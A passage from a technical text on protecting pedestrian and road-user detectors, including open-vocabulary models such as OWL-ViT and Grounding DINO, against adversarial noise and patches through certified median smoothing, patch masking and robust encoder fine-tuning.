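A different way to deal with adaptive attacks is to prove that no noise within some budget can succeed. Winter and colleagues describe one such method for detectors, median smoothing, which works without retraining. The software adds strong random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each, and takes the median of each output, such as the position of a box's left edge. Adversarial noise δ with an L2 norm of at most r can move this median only within fixed limits:

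$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\ \le\ \mathrm{median}(x+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random noise, q<sub>p</sub>(x) is the value that a share p of the outputs on noisy copies of x fall below, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If r equals σ, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If these are 498 and 503 pixels for a pedestrian's left edge, no noise of size r can move the median outside this range, apart from small sampling errors.

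These guarantees cover only very weak noise when it is spread across the whole image. With pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing all 1.8 million values of a 1000 by 600 pixel image by 8 levels gives an L2 norm of about 42. A guarantee with r = 0.25 covers noise about 170 times smaller. Extending it to 42 with the same percentiles would require random noise with a standard deviation of 42, which would completely hide the scene.

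Guarantees against patches are more practical in principle, because the software can mask one part of the image at a time and check whether an object appears. But this is slow. Wu and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker, a method of this kind, took almost 97 times as long as the plain detector.

### Protecting open-vocabulary detectors

All the training experiments and filter tests above used fixed-class detectors, so their figures may not apply to OWL-ViT or Grounding DINO. The methods can mostly be adapted. ASD changes the image before detection, so it would work with any detector, though running a large open-vocabulary model four times per frame may be too slow for a vehicle. Adversarial training needs more care, because these detectors are flexible only as long as their image and text vectors match, and retraining on a few classes of road user could damage that match.

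Robust fine-tuning of the image encoder is one way to limit that damage. Let f₀ be the original encoder and f<sub>φ</sub> a copy with adjustable weights φ. Training then minimises

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f_\varphi(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The new encoder learns to give a noisy image the same embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one. Training needs no labels or prompts. Since the new embeddings stay close to the originals, existing text prompts should still match them.

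In the OWL-ViT example, noise had to turn a pedestrian's embedding by 3 degrees to remove the detection at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose noise can move an embedding of length 1 by a distance of 0.2, which is a turn of about 11 degrees. If fine-tuning reduced that distance to 0.04, the turn would be about 2.3 degrees and the pedestrian would stay above the threshold. These numbers are invented. A test of such an encoder should measure how far noise can turn an embedding, and compare that with the turn needed to remove a detection.

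Winter and colleagues report that conventional detectors become significantly more robust, with no change to their architecture, when they start from a backbone pre-trained on adversarial examples. This is somewhat encouraging for Grounding DINO, but protecting its image backbone would still leave the layers that mix image and text features exposed. Noise that survives the backbone could disturb those layers, so the fine-tuning might need to cover the whole detector. An adaptive test would then have to compute noise on the final detector, with the operator's real prompts, instead of attacking the encoder alone.
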